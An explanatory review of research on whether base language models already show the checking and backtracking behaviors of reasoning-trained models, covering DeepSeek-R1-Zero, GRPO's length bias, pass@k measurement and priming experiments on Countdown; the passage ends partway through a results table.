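# Evidence that base language models already contain the reasoning behaviors of thinking models

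## Base models, thinking models and what "already contains" can mean

A base language model is a neural network trained only to predict the next piece of a text. A thinking model is a language model that, after further training, writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In that chain it checks results, abandons failing approaches and splits problems into parts. Base models do these things less often and less effectively. Researchers disagree about whether the further training adds the ability to check and backtrack, or mainly the habit of doing so at the right moment. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the question as still under debate.

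### How developers make a base model

Developers train a base model on trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, a program randomly draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce different texts, so any statement about what a base model does is a statement about how often it does it.

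A base model continues text, so it may follow a mathematics problem with another problem, as a textbook would, instead of answering it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more reliably when a template framed the text as a conversation with an assistant. The Qwen2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, answered every time without a template. This led the researchers to suspect that Alibaba had included question-and-answer text in the pretraining data, so models called "base" may differ in how much of this text they have already seen.

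The base model at the center of the dispute is DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. The company acknowledges in the supplement to the *Nature* version of its paper, DeepSeek-AI (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, that this text included a substantial amount of mathematics and code, and with it many worked examples of reasoning. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. A model trained on such text probably learned at least some of the ways people, or other models, check their work.

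### Two routes to a thinking model

One route is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer or a set of tests for a program, marks each attempt right or wrong. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the successful attempts and lowers it for the rest. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others in its group:

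advantage of attempt *i* = (reward of *i* − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are correct, and each correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean, so the rewards give no reason to favor one attempt over another.

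The other route is distillation. A stronger thinking model, the teacher, writes solutions, and developers train a second model, the student, to predict them token by token. DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models this way, without reinforcement learning, on 800,000 samples generated with its thinking model DeepSeek-R1.

RLVR trains a model on text it generated itself, while distillation uses text from another source, which can include reasoning steps the student would hardly ever have produced. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, conclude that distillation can bring in new reasoning patterns, while current RLVR stays within what the base model can already produce. In DeepSeek-AI's supplement, Qwen2.5-32B scored 47.0% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school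 students, after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% after distillation.

Many thinking models combine supervised training and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 went through rounds of both, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) describes each stage. This combination makes R1 a poor test case, much less clean than its predecessor.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its aha moment

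DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, with no supervised stage in between (DeepSeek-AI, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). It used a prompt template with instructions to put the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to getting the answer right and following that format. Neither part rewarded checking, backtracking or any other style of reasoning. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

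Average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew steadily longer. DeepSeek also published part of a response from an intermediate version of the model. Asked for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, the model squared the equation twice, reached a fourth-degree equation, and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. DeepSeek presented this moment and a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" as a sign that the right incentives had led the model to develop advanced strategies by itself.

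The word counts behind this are suggestive but rather coarse. Three people chose ten reflective words, whose total count rose five- to seven-fold over training. But the list includes "but" and "however", which appear in all sorts of sentences. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. At step 8,200 the company also doubled the maximum response length, and length and accuracy both jumped. Some of the late surge in "wait" may therefore come from longer responses.

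More importantly, a curve of this kind shows that a behavior became common, but not what the model could do at the start. Liu and colleagues soon reported reflective passages in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base itself, and the dispute grew from there.

DeepSeek anticipated the objection that its base model had picked up the style from thinking models' output on the web. It ran similar training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's o1, the first thinking model. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. This is decent evidence that RLVR can work without thinking-model output in the pretraining data. The behaviors could still have come from ordinary human mathematics in that data, which is the source that people who say base models already contain them mostly have in mind.

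### Four behaviors in one solution

Most of the research concerns four behaviors that Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) singled out in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* because they depart from linear reasoning. Verification means systematically checking results. Backtracking means explicitly revising an approach after an error or dead end. Subgoal setting means breaking a problem into manageable steps, and backward chaining means working from the desired outcome toward the starting point. The invented solution below shows all four. The task is to make 42 from 3, 5, 6 and 8, using each number once.

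| Text of the solution | Behavior |
|---|---|
| 6 × 8 = 48, which is close. Now I have to take away 6, using 3 and 5. | (ordinary forward step) |
| 3 and 5 give 8, 2 or 15, never 6. This won't work, so I'll drop 6 × 8. | Backtracking |
| Start from the target instead: 42 is 6 × 7. | Backward chaining |
| So first I need to make 7 out of 3, 5 and 8. | Subgoal setting |
| 3 × 5 − 8 = 7, which gives 6 × (3 × 5 − 8). | (ordinary forward step) |
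| Check: 15 − 8 = 7, 6 × 7 = 42, and each number appears once. | Verification |

Gandhi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to assign the labels, which describe the visible text and do not show whether a step helped. For example, a step labeled as a check can repeat the original mistake. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 often returns to problem formulations it has already examined, which looks a lot like careful reasoning in the text but which they call rumination.

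### Four readings of "already contains"

The statement that a base model already contains a reasoning behavior can mean at least four things:

1. The behavior appears in text sampled from the base model.
2. The base model has an internal representation tied to the behavior.
3. The base model can carry out the behavior effectively once something triggers it.
4. Correct solutions that use the behavior have a usable probability under the base model.

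Appearance in text is the easiest sense of "already contains" to test. Researchers sample text from the base model and count how often the behavior appears, using keywords or a classifier. A positive result shows that the behavior was not wholly absent. It is little evidence of whether the behavior helps, since a model can write "wait" and carry on exactly as before.

Researchers look for an internal representation in the model's activations, the list of numbers that the network passes from layer to layer as it processes a token (1,536 numbers in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B). The activations hold whatever the model has computed about the text so far. The list can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a steering vector is a direction in that space. During generation, the experimenter replaces the activations *h* at some layer with *h* + *cv*, where *v* is the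 vector and *c* sets the strength. If the model then backtracks more, *v* is a steering vector for backtracking.

In their survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) say that work locating such directions in base models suggests that later training mainly reshapes and uses existing representations. The test alone doesn't establish this, because a base model might need a direction for "the writer is changing course" only to predict what people write after a mistake, and never use it when solving a problem itself.

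Effective use on a trigger is a stronger property, and testing it takes an intervention scored by accuracy. The experimenter leaves the base model's weights alone, supplies a trigger at chosen points (a steering vector, say, or a single borrowed word) and measures how many problems the model now solves. The usual score is the gap recovered:

gap recovered = (accuracy with trigger − base accuracy) / (trained model's accuracy − base accuracy)

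If the base model solves 40% of problems, the trained model 80% and the triggered base model 70%, the trigger recovers 75% of the gap. It is hard to make sure the trigger gives the base model little information. A word borrowed from the trained model might only signal the base model to start checking, or it might contain the idea that the base model was missing.

The test for usable probability is repeated sampling. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

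pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* = 0.02 per attempt, a single attempt nearly always fails, but pass@64 is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%, and pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises *p* to 0.5 on the same problem, pass@1 becomes 25 times higher, while pass@256 barely changes. Researchers therefore use a large *k* to test whether a model can solve a problem at all, and *k* = 1 to test how reliably it does.

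The formula holds for one problem at a time. On a benchmark where half the problems have *p* = 0.04 and half have *p* = 0, the average *p* is again 0.02, but average pass@64 is only about 46%.

Yue and colleagues, who made pass@k central to the debate, discuss two caveats. In mathematics, a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning, and more attempts mean more lucky guesses, so they read a subset of the solutions by hand. And with a large enough *k*, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually spell out a correct proof. "Usable" therefore has to refer to a realistic number of attempts, and they used between 128 and 1,024. Pass@k also doesn't directly measure reasoning behaviors, because a correct solution may contain no backtracking or verification.

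A model can have some of these properties without others. It may constantly write reflective phrases without improving its answers, or have a clear internal direction for a behavior that almost never appears in its text. Much of the apparent disagreement in this literature comes from treating evidence for one meaning of "already contains" as if it contradicted a denial of another.

### When, not how

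The slogan that training teaches models when to reason, not how, comes from the title of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025). They distinguish a reasoning mechanism, which is a single operation such as verifying an intermediate result, from a heuristic that decides when to use which mechanism. They claim that the base model can already carry out the individual behaviors effectively when triggered, and that reinforcement learning mostly changes when the model uses each one. Reflective words in sampled text are not enough to settle this claim. Venhoff and colleagues make it only for reinforcement learning, because they think distillation changes the mechanisms as well.

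If the claim is right, controlling from outside when the base model uses each reasoning behavior should close most of the accuracy gap, with the model's own weights still producing the reasoning. Very small trained changes should be enough, and the base model should catch up with the trained one when both get many attempts. If RLVR instead builds new abilities, the triggered behaviors should be ineffective, with checks that miss errors and restarts that don't lead to a solution. The trained model should also solve some problems that the base model fails at any practical number of attempts *k*. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues for this second view, in which RLVR improves solvable sub-tasks until the model can chain them into reasoning paths that the base model lacked.

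The predictions are less opposed than they look. If a solution depends on ten steps and the base model gets each one right 68% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 2% of the time. Raising each step to 95% raises that to about 60%. Repeated sampling would show that the base model could already reach the solution, whether the improvement came from choosing the right moment to check or from checking more competently.

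RLVR can reinforce only what the model sometimes samples, because it trains on the model's own attempts and, as Gandhi and colleagues stress, amplifies only behaviors that occur in successful ones. But each update also changes what the model samples next. Training can therefore make one fragment of a procedure common, then reward its combination with another, and over thousands of steps produce a procedure that the original base model had practically no chance of writing.

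*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes reweighting behavior that is rare but reachable from changing what is reachable at all. It acknowledges that reinforcement learning can contribute to the second kind of change when combined with search, interaction or new information. But what counts as reachable depends on the number of attempts. A solution with a probability of one in ten billion per attempt is formally possible under the base model, but a run of 5.3 million attempts like DeepSeek's would almost certainly never produce it. If a trained model produces that solution routinely, the intermediate stages of training must have made it reachable.

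## Reflection in the text that base models write

If reinforcement learning taught DeepSeek-R1-Zero to stop and reconsider, its base model should rarely or never do so. Researchers can test this by sampling the base model before training starts. Within weeks of R1-Zero's release, a group at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore ran this kind of test and found reflective phrases in almost every base model it tried. Later findings on where those phrases come from and whether they help solve problems are much less favorable to base models.

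### Sampling before any reinforcement learning

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, ran a pilot study on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. They sampled eight responses per problem at each of ten temperatures from base models in the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math, Rho-Math and Llama families. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and near zero the model almost always picks the most probable one. They then searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck", "try again" and "let's think again", and found them in every family except Llama. The phrases were more common at higher temperatures, and most common in Qwen2.5, the family used in most open attempts to reproduce R1-Zero.

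The pilot study left out DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained. In their longer paper of March 2025, Liu and colleagues ran this model on their own machines with DeepSeek's prompt template and used a stricter definition of reflection. A response now counted only if it contained one of fifteen phrases, such as "re-evaluate", "double-check" or "go over the steps", and GPT-4o-mini also classified it as containing self-reflection. The list omits "wait" and "try again" because both produced too many false positives.

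The keyword search and the model judge make different mistakes. The keyword search matched a response containing the words "increase k and check again", which describe a step in an algorithm rather than a second thought. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, labeled as self-reflection a search for the greatest number below 500 divisible by both 3 and 4. The response tried 496, noted that 3 does not divide it and moved on to 492, without having made a mistake to reconsider.

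Liu and colleagues found what they call a decent amount of self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base's responses, and they print three examples. In a trigonometry problem, the model wrote "Aha!", but only to introduce an identity. In a problem about pay for dog walking, it reached an equation with no valid solution and proposed to verify the conditions again. In the best example, a question about Pascal's triangle, the model interrupted itself with "\*awkward silence\* Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." It then gave the correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows, (*n* + 1)!/(2!(*n* − 1)!).

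So some reflection was present before reinforcement learning, even in DeepSeek's own base model. But studies differ in how much they find. The pilot study listed no reflective phrases for Llama-3.1-8B, while the March paper reports that Llama often wrote "think again". Both studies used 500 MATH questions and the same sampling plan, and neither explains the difference.

The prompt template matters at least as much. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 69.0% of MATH-500, a standard test of 500 MATH problems, when given only the question. It solved 50.6% with Qwen's own chat template and none with DeepSeek's R1 template. When Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reinforcement learning, it averaged about 40% across five benchmarks with every template, given suitable training questions. The gain measured before and after training with a bad template therefore includes the recovery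 of an ability that the template had suppressed.

### What the base model had already read

The main objection to this sampling is that a recent base model may have been trained on text much like a thinking model's output, which would make its reflection poor evidence of what ordinary pretraining produces. The worry is well founded for Qwen2.5-Math, since Alibaba put question-and-answer pairs from a chat model into the pretraining data. Liu and colleagues warn that these base models already resemble models with supervised training, and they advise care in using them to reproduce R1-Zero.

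They also made such a model on purpose. They took Llama-3.2-3B, which is weak at mathematics, and continued its pretraining on mathematical web text and then, for one version, on questions joined to their answers. After reinforcement learning, the original Llama solved 10.0% of MATH-500, the version trained only on web text solved 38.0%, and the version also trained on questions and answers solved 50.0%. Before reinforcement learning, that last version had solved only 0.6%, compared with the original's 6.4%. Someone who saw only its scores before and after would have concluded that reinforcement learning built the ability from almost nothing.

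DeepSeek-V3-Base is a less clear case. DeepSeek states that it did not deliberately add synthetic text, but the web pages it used included answers from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the company told the journal's referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. This denial addresses deliberate copying, but not how much machine-written reasoning the base model picked up from the web. Nobody outside the company can measure that amount, because DeepSeek has not published the data.

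DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* concludes that pretrained models inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati gives the example of a model whose 15 most probable guesses already include the correct answer. Training can then make that answer the most probable one.

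The best evidence on contamination comes from models whose developers published every stage of training. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training of OLMo-3 7B, a fully open model. Its developers added thinking-model output during mid-training, a later phase of pretraining on selected data.

| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
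|---|---|---|
| After the main pretraining stage | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| After reinforcement learning on the base model | 12.68 | 84.9% |

Sampling only the finished base model would correctly show that it reflects before any reinforcement learning, but not that the word became a hundred times more frequent in the training stage that introduced thinking-model output. The claim that base models already contain the behaviors of thinking models is close to circular for a model like this, because it was trained on those models' output.

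Kou and colleagues also examined 18 cases of reinforcement learning applied directly to base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". In 17 of them, the trained model still wrote it less than once per 20,000 tokens, although accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points across the 18. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B used the word four times in 2.4 million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, though the template had lowered the base model's score. The exception, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base, began to write sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." They suspect that the word was latent in that base model, whose pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data. In contrast, when models that started from a base without the word were distilled on written reasoning traces, 13 of 14 began to use it.

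These results fit the view that reinforcement learning amplifies what the base model already does, at least in vocabulary. They are less useful for understanding R1-Zero, because the largest model in the comparison has 32 billion parameters, against 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3-Base, and DeepSeek-V3-Base already used "wait".

### Why longer answers are weak evidence

DeepSeek also pointed to R1-Zero's steadily growing responses as a sign that the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues argue in their March paper that the training algorithm can lengthen responses by itself. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses. Leaving out a safeguard that limits the size of each update, the quantity it maximizes is

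(1/*G*) × Σ over responses *i* of [ (1/*L*ᵢ) × Σ over tokens *t* of *r*ᵢₜ × *A*ᵢ ]

where *G* is the number of responses in the group, *L*ᵢ the length of response *i* in tokens, *A*ᵢ its advantage, and *r*ᵢₜ the probability of token *t* under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Each token therefore receives a push of *A*ᵢ/*L*ᵢ.

In the earlier example of 16 attempts with 4 correct, each wrong response has an advantage of about −0.58. Dividing by length gives each token a push of −0.00116 in a wrong response of 500 tokens, and a tenth of that in one of 5,000 tokens. Training therefore discourages each token of a long wrong response less than each token of a short one. Among correct responses, dividing by length favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger upward push. Wrong responses should therefore grow longer, whether or not the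 extra text contains any checking.

Liu and colleagues removed the division by length. They also removed the division by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. They compared this version, Dr. GRPO, with the original on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Responses lengthened under both as the reward rose, but after the rise slowed, they kept lengthening only with the original algorithm. Wrong answers on the test benchmarks were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. Five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, use the same division by length. These include the implementations behind two well-known reproductions of R1-Zero, so the reproductions that reported growing length are not independent confirmation.

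But the bias probably does not explain most of the growth in R1-Zero's responses. Liu and colleagues also measured responses to MATH questions before and after DeepSeek's training. Both correct and incorrect responses became about eight times as long, with correct ones growing from an average of 621 characters to 4,965 and incorrect ones from 1,039 to 8,206. A bias that favors short correct answers cannot by itself make correct answers longer, so writing more must have improved R1-Zero's results, or at least not harmed them.

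But longer responses do not necessarily contain more reflection. In the pilot study, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,000 MATH problems. Its responses became shorter for about 1,700 update steps and then longer, but the number of reflective phrases did not follow the same curve. In a second experiment, on the arithmetic game Countdown, they attributed a similar fall and rise in length to the reward. A response received 0 if the program could not read its answer, 0.1 if the format was right but the answer was wrong, and 1 if the answer was correct. Up to step 88, the model mostly learned to finish in time and format its answer, which eliminated long, rambling responses. After that, it increased its reward by making more attempts within a response, which made responses longer again. The base model had already made such repeated attempts, so they did not first appear when the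 length increased.

### Planted errors in unfinished models

Sampling is limited as a test of reflection because a model has nothing to correct when its reasoning is right. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), from the company Essential AI, gets around this by supplying the mistakes. The researchers took worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code and logic and had a stronger model, GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, plant small errors that led to a wrong answer. They built the misleading text for general-knowledge questions another way. They then appended "Wait," and let the model under test continue. They used the term "situational reflection" for recovering from a mistake the model had not made itself. To test self-reflection, they gave the model one of its own failed solutions.

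The models were 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2, saved over the course of pretraining at sizes of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. OLMo-2 is a more convincing subject than OLMo-3 or Qwen2.5 because it shows little sign of thinking-model style. Kou and colleagues found that the finished 7B base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens. Yet a 7B checkpoint trained on 198 billion tokens, about 5% of the eventual 4 trillion, could continue the supplied "Wait," with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

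The headline numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Across the 240 combinations of six tasks and 40 checkpoints, the checkpoint recovered from at least one planted error in 231. For the models' own errors, the number is 154. But one success is enough for a combination to count, and the data sets contain up to 9,070 items. The researchers also count every correct answer as reflection, even if the text never mentions a mistake. They call this implicit reflection, and it could include cases where a model ignored the faulty solution and started over.

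Across the six tasks, accuracy after planted errors rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with an average correlation of 0.76. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, the improvement came from responses that explicitly identified an error (correlation 0.86), while the rate of success without identifying an error hardly changed (0.01). DeepSeek-V3 labeled which responses contained explicit reflection. In a check against human labels, at least 95% of its positive labels were correct, but it missed 25% to 40% of the real cases, so the reported rates of explicit reflection are more likely too low than too high.

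When the errors were the models' own, the rate of explicit reflection on GSM8K still rose with compute (0.75), but accuracy rose much less clearly (0.26). On the trivia questions, the figures were 0.73 and 0.09. More pretraining made the models more likely to say that they had gone wrong without making them reliably better at correcting their mistakes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models because the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had failed, which leaves the hardest ones.

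The researchers also varied the words they appended to the faulty GSM8K solutions. Accuracy was lowest with nothing added, highest with "Wait, I made a mistake", and in between with "Wait," alone. They found that the middle case was a mixture of the other two:

accuracy with "Wait," ≈ *e* × *B* + (1 − *e*) × *A*

Here *e* is the share of responses in which the model acknowledges an error, *B* is the accuracy when the added words are an admission of a mistake, and *A* is the accuracy from implicit reflection when nothing is added. With hypothetical values of 60% for *B*, 20% for *A* and 40% for *e*, accuracy is 36%. More pretraining raised *e*, so later checkpoints more often acknowledged an error after a neutral "Wait,".

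This looks like early support for the idea that base models can correct themselves and mainly fail to start doing so. One could object that the evidence is weak, because "I made a mistake" is true of every item in the test and therefore gives the model useful information. On a new problem, the model would have to detect any mistake without being told.

### Whether the reflection helps

In their pilot study, Liu and colleagues already doubted that reflection usually helps. In responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they found that reflection sometimes confirmed a correct answer or corrected a wrong one. But one response changed the correct *x* = 12 to *x* = 4, and others kept reflecting without ever reaching an answer. They call these last two patterns superficial self-reflection. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases occurred in responses with wrong answers, at every temperature.

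That last result is weaker evidence than it seems, because with the template Liu and colleagues used, this model solves only about a third of MATH-500, so randomly placed phrases would also appear mostly in wrong answers. Hard problems probably also lead to both more errors and more reflection, and a response stuck in a loop can add the same phrase to the count many times. Still, the case studies show that a base model's reflection can be empty or harmful. Liu and colleagues think that reinforcement learning gradually turns superficial reflection into effective reflection. If so, the base model already reflected before that training, but its reflection was not yet reliably effective.

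In the appendix to the March paper, Liu and colleagues tested whether reflection improves accuracy in R1-Zero, which was fully trained. They selected questions on which R1-Zero reflected in at least one of eight responses, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective responses were no more accurate. Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty, which is an improvement on the pilot study. But R1-Zero solves about 96% of MATH-500, and on an easy question both groups may be right every time, so "no more accurate" can mean that the two groups tied.

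Reinforcement learning does not get rid of harmful reflection either. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model this way and describes what it calls "Oops Moments". In one, the model found the right answer, wrote "Wait, let me double check...", added a condition about non-isomorphic graphs that was not in the problem, and answered 15 instead.

The largest attempt to measure all this is by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1-8B with GRPO, saved checkpoints along the way, and collected more than a million responses to cryptic crossword clues, MATH-500 problems and Rush Hour puzzles, in which the solver slides cars around to free one of them. GPT-4o labeled each response for a reasoning shift, meaning that the model drops one strategy midway and takes up another. An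 aha moment has to meet a higher standard. For a given problem and a checkpoint *k*, it requires that

1. at every earlier checkpoint, the probability of solving the problem was below a threshold δ₁;
2. at every earlier checkpoint, the probability of a shift was below a threshold δ₂;
3. at checkpoint *k*, P(correct | shift) − P(correct) > δ₃.

In other words, the model previously failed and did not change course, but now the responses in which it changes course do better than its responses overall. This is a sensible way to make DeepSeek's story measurable. Pooled over tasks and settings, only 1.79% of samples met the formal test, even though d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro set δ₃ barely above zero. With eight samples per problem at each temperature, some of those will have met it by luck.

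Ordinary shifts occurred in 6.31% of responses. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, responses with a shift were correct 2.57% of the time and those without one 16.44%. This gap is mostly an artifact of pooling tasks, because about five sixths of that model's shifts come from Rush Hour, which it almost never solves with or without a shift. On MATH-500 alone the figures are 14.4% and 32.7%, and the disadvantage shrinks to about 8 percentage points when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compare responses to the same problem. On crosswords, responses with a shift did better by 10.5 points in one of the paper's comparisons and worse by 6.2 points in another over the same number of responses, so the crossword results are probably best set aside.

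An 8-point disadvantage on the same problem is still not evidence that changing course does damage. Models presumably change course more often when an attempt is going badly, much as people who see a doctor are on average sicker than people who don't. The right comparison would be with what the model would have answered had it carried on, and observation alone can't supply that. (When the experimenters themselves told the model to reconsider and try again, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.)

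It is also unclear how far these results carry over to R1-Zero. Training improved the small Qwen model only from 31% to 35% on MATH-500, and Llama from 40% to 48%, whereas R1-Zero's accuracy on the much harder AIME rose about fivefold. The criteria for labeling a shift are also strict. For DeepSeek-R1, which constantly re-examines its work, the paper gives a shift rate of about 5% in one place and at most 0.25% in another. Routine checking of a calculation rarely counts as a shift, though it may provide most of the benefit.

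### What a count of phrases can show

If a model wrote a reflective phrase before reinforcement learning, then reinforcement learning did not create it, which is enough to refute the strongest version of DeepSeek's account. How often the phrase appears is much harder to interpret, because the count depends on the phrases chosen and the sampling settings. Liu and colleagues found Qwen2.5 to be the most reflective family, with phrases like "check again" and "re-evaluate". Kou and colleagues looked for "wait" and similar openers like "hmm" and "hold on", and found almost none in the same family. The OLMo-3 model trained with reinforcement learning wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at temperature 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6, where 29% of its responses reached the length limit.

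Replacing keywords with a model judge does not solve the problem. Kou and colleagues had experts label 60 sentences from OLMo-3 before and after reinforcement learning. Weighted to represent all the text, the experts' labels imply that 1.3% of sentences revised something before and 15.9% after. One model judge's labels for the same sentences showed a fall from 26.0% to 12.9%, while a second judge's labels roughly matched the experts'. Sixty sentences is a small sample, but the first judge's error is a problem for this literature because it would make base models look far more reflective than they are.

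Kou and colleagues also tested whether "wait" carries any information. They gave OLMo-3 the opening steps of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether the word appeared within the next two sentences. The base model wrote it after 47.1% of the faulty openings and 19.9% of the correct ones. After reinforcement learning the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%. A standard measure of how well a signal separates two cases is

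*d*′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. It rose from 0.77 to 1.29. So the base model's "wait" was already far from random, and training improved its timing, which is what the slogan about learning when would predict. The base model had read thinking-model output, though, and the test stops at the word. It does not record whether the model went on to fix the error.

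In the reverse experiment, Kou and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to write "Wait," by fine-tuning it on 512 correct solutions full of the word, then trained it with their own version of GRPO. After 400 steps, the word no longer appeared in 3 million tokens of output, while accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Someone who measured reflection by counting "wait" would conclude that the model had lost its ability to reflect while its accuracy nearly doubled. To find out whether a behavior matters, researchers have to change how often a model uses it and measure the effect on accuracy.

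## Changing a model's behaviors before reinforcement learning

Gandhi and colleagues changed how often a base model checks its work and backtracks, then measured how much it gained from reinforcement learning. They started with two base models of the same size that had responded very differently to the same training. Only one of them did much checking or backtracking beforehand. When the researchers first taught these behaviors to the other, a popular model that largely lacked them, it caught up. This is probably the best evidence that a model's initial behaviors affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning.

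### Two base models and one game

In the arithmetic game Countdown, the player combines given numbers with the four basic operations to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi and colleagues chose the game because it requires search and planning but little mathematical knowledge, so a model can't fail just because it never learned a theorem.

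They trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for 250 steps with PPO, which resembles GRPO but uses a second network to estimate how well an attempt is going. Each correct answer earned a reward of 1, and correct formatting earned a bonus of 0.1. Both models started with similarly low accuracy. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and its accuracy began to climb. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

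GPT-4o-mini then counted the four behaviors in responses from the untrained models. Gandhi and colleagues plot the average counts and discuss how the models rank, but don't give exact figures. Qwen-2.5-3B showed substantially more of all four behaviors than Llama-3.2-3B, and also showed more than Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times its size. The large Llama generally used the behaviors more than the small one but still rarely backtracked. During training, Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while the small Llama showed little of any behavior throughout.

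Rough arithmetic shows why the starting rate could matter so much. Each training step used 256 problems with four attempts at each, or 1,024 attempts. Suppose that 5% of the attempts with backtracking succeed. If a fifth of all attempts contain backtracking, each step has about ten successful examples of it to reinforce. If only one attempt in a thousand contains it, a successful example turns up about once every 20 steps, so training can rarely reinforce it.

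### Priming with a thousand examples

Two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't alone show that the behaviors caused the difference in their results. Gandhi and colleagues therefore used priming, a brief period of supervised training on examples of chosen behaviors before reinforcement learning. They had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to 1,200 Countdown problems, with instructions to use certain behaviors and no others. They fine-tuned the base models on 1,000 of these solutions for five passes, then ran the same reinforcement learning as before.

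Five of the datasets contained backtracking, alone, with one of the other three behaviors, or with all three. Two more were controls that tested whether any extra text would help. One had empty chains of thought, and the other had placeholder tokens that made its chains of thought as long as those in the four-behavior dataset. The researchers also made a version of the four-behavior dataset in which every solution ended in a wrong answer.

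| Priming examples | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Backtracking, alone or with other behaviors | Both models improve substantially, and Llama can match or exceed unprimed Qwen |
| All four behaviors, wrong answers only | Llama does as well as with correct answers |
| Empty chain of thought | Llama reaches about 30–35%, much like the unprimed model |
| Placeholder tokens of matching length | Llama reaches about 30–35%, much like the unprimed model |

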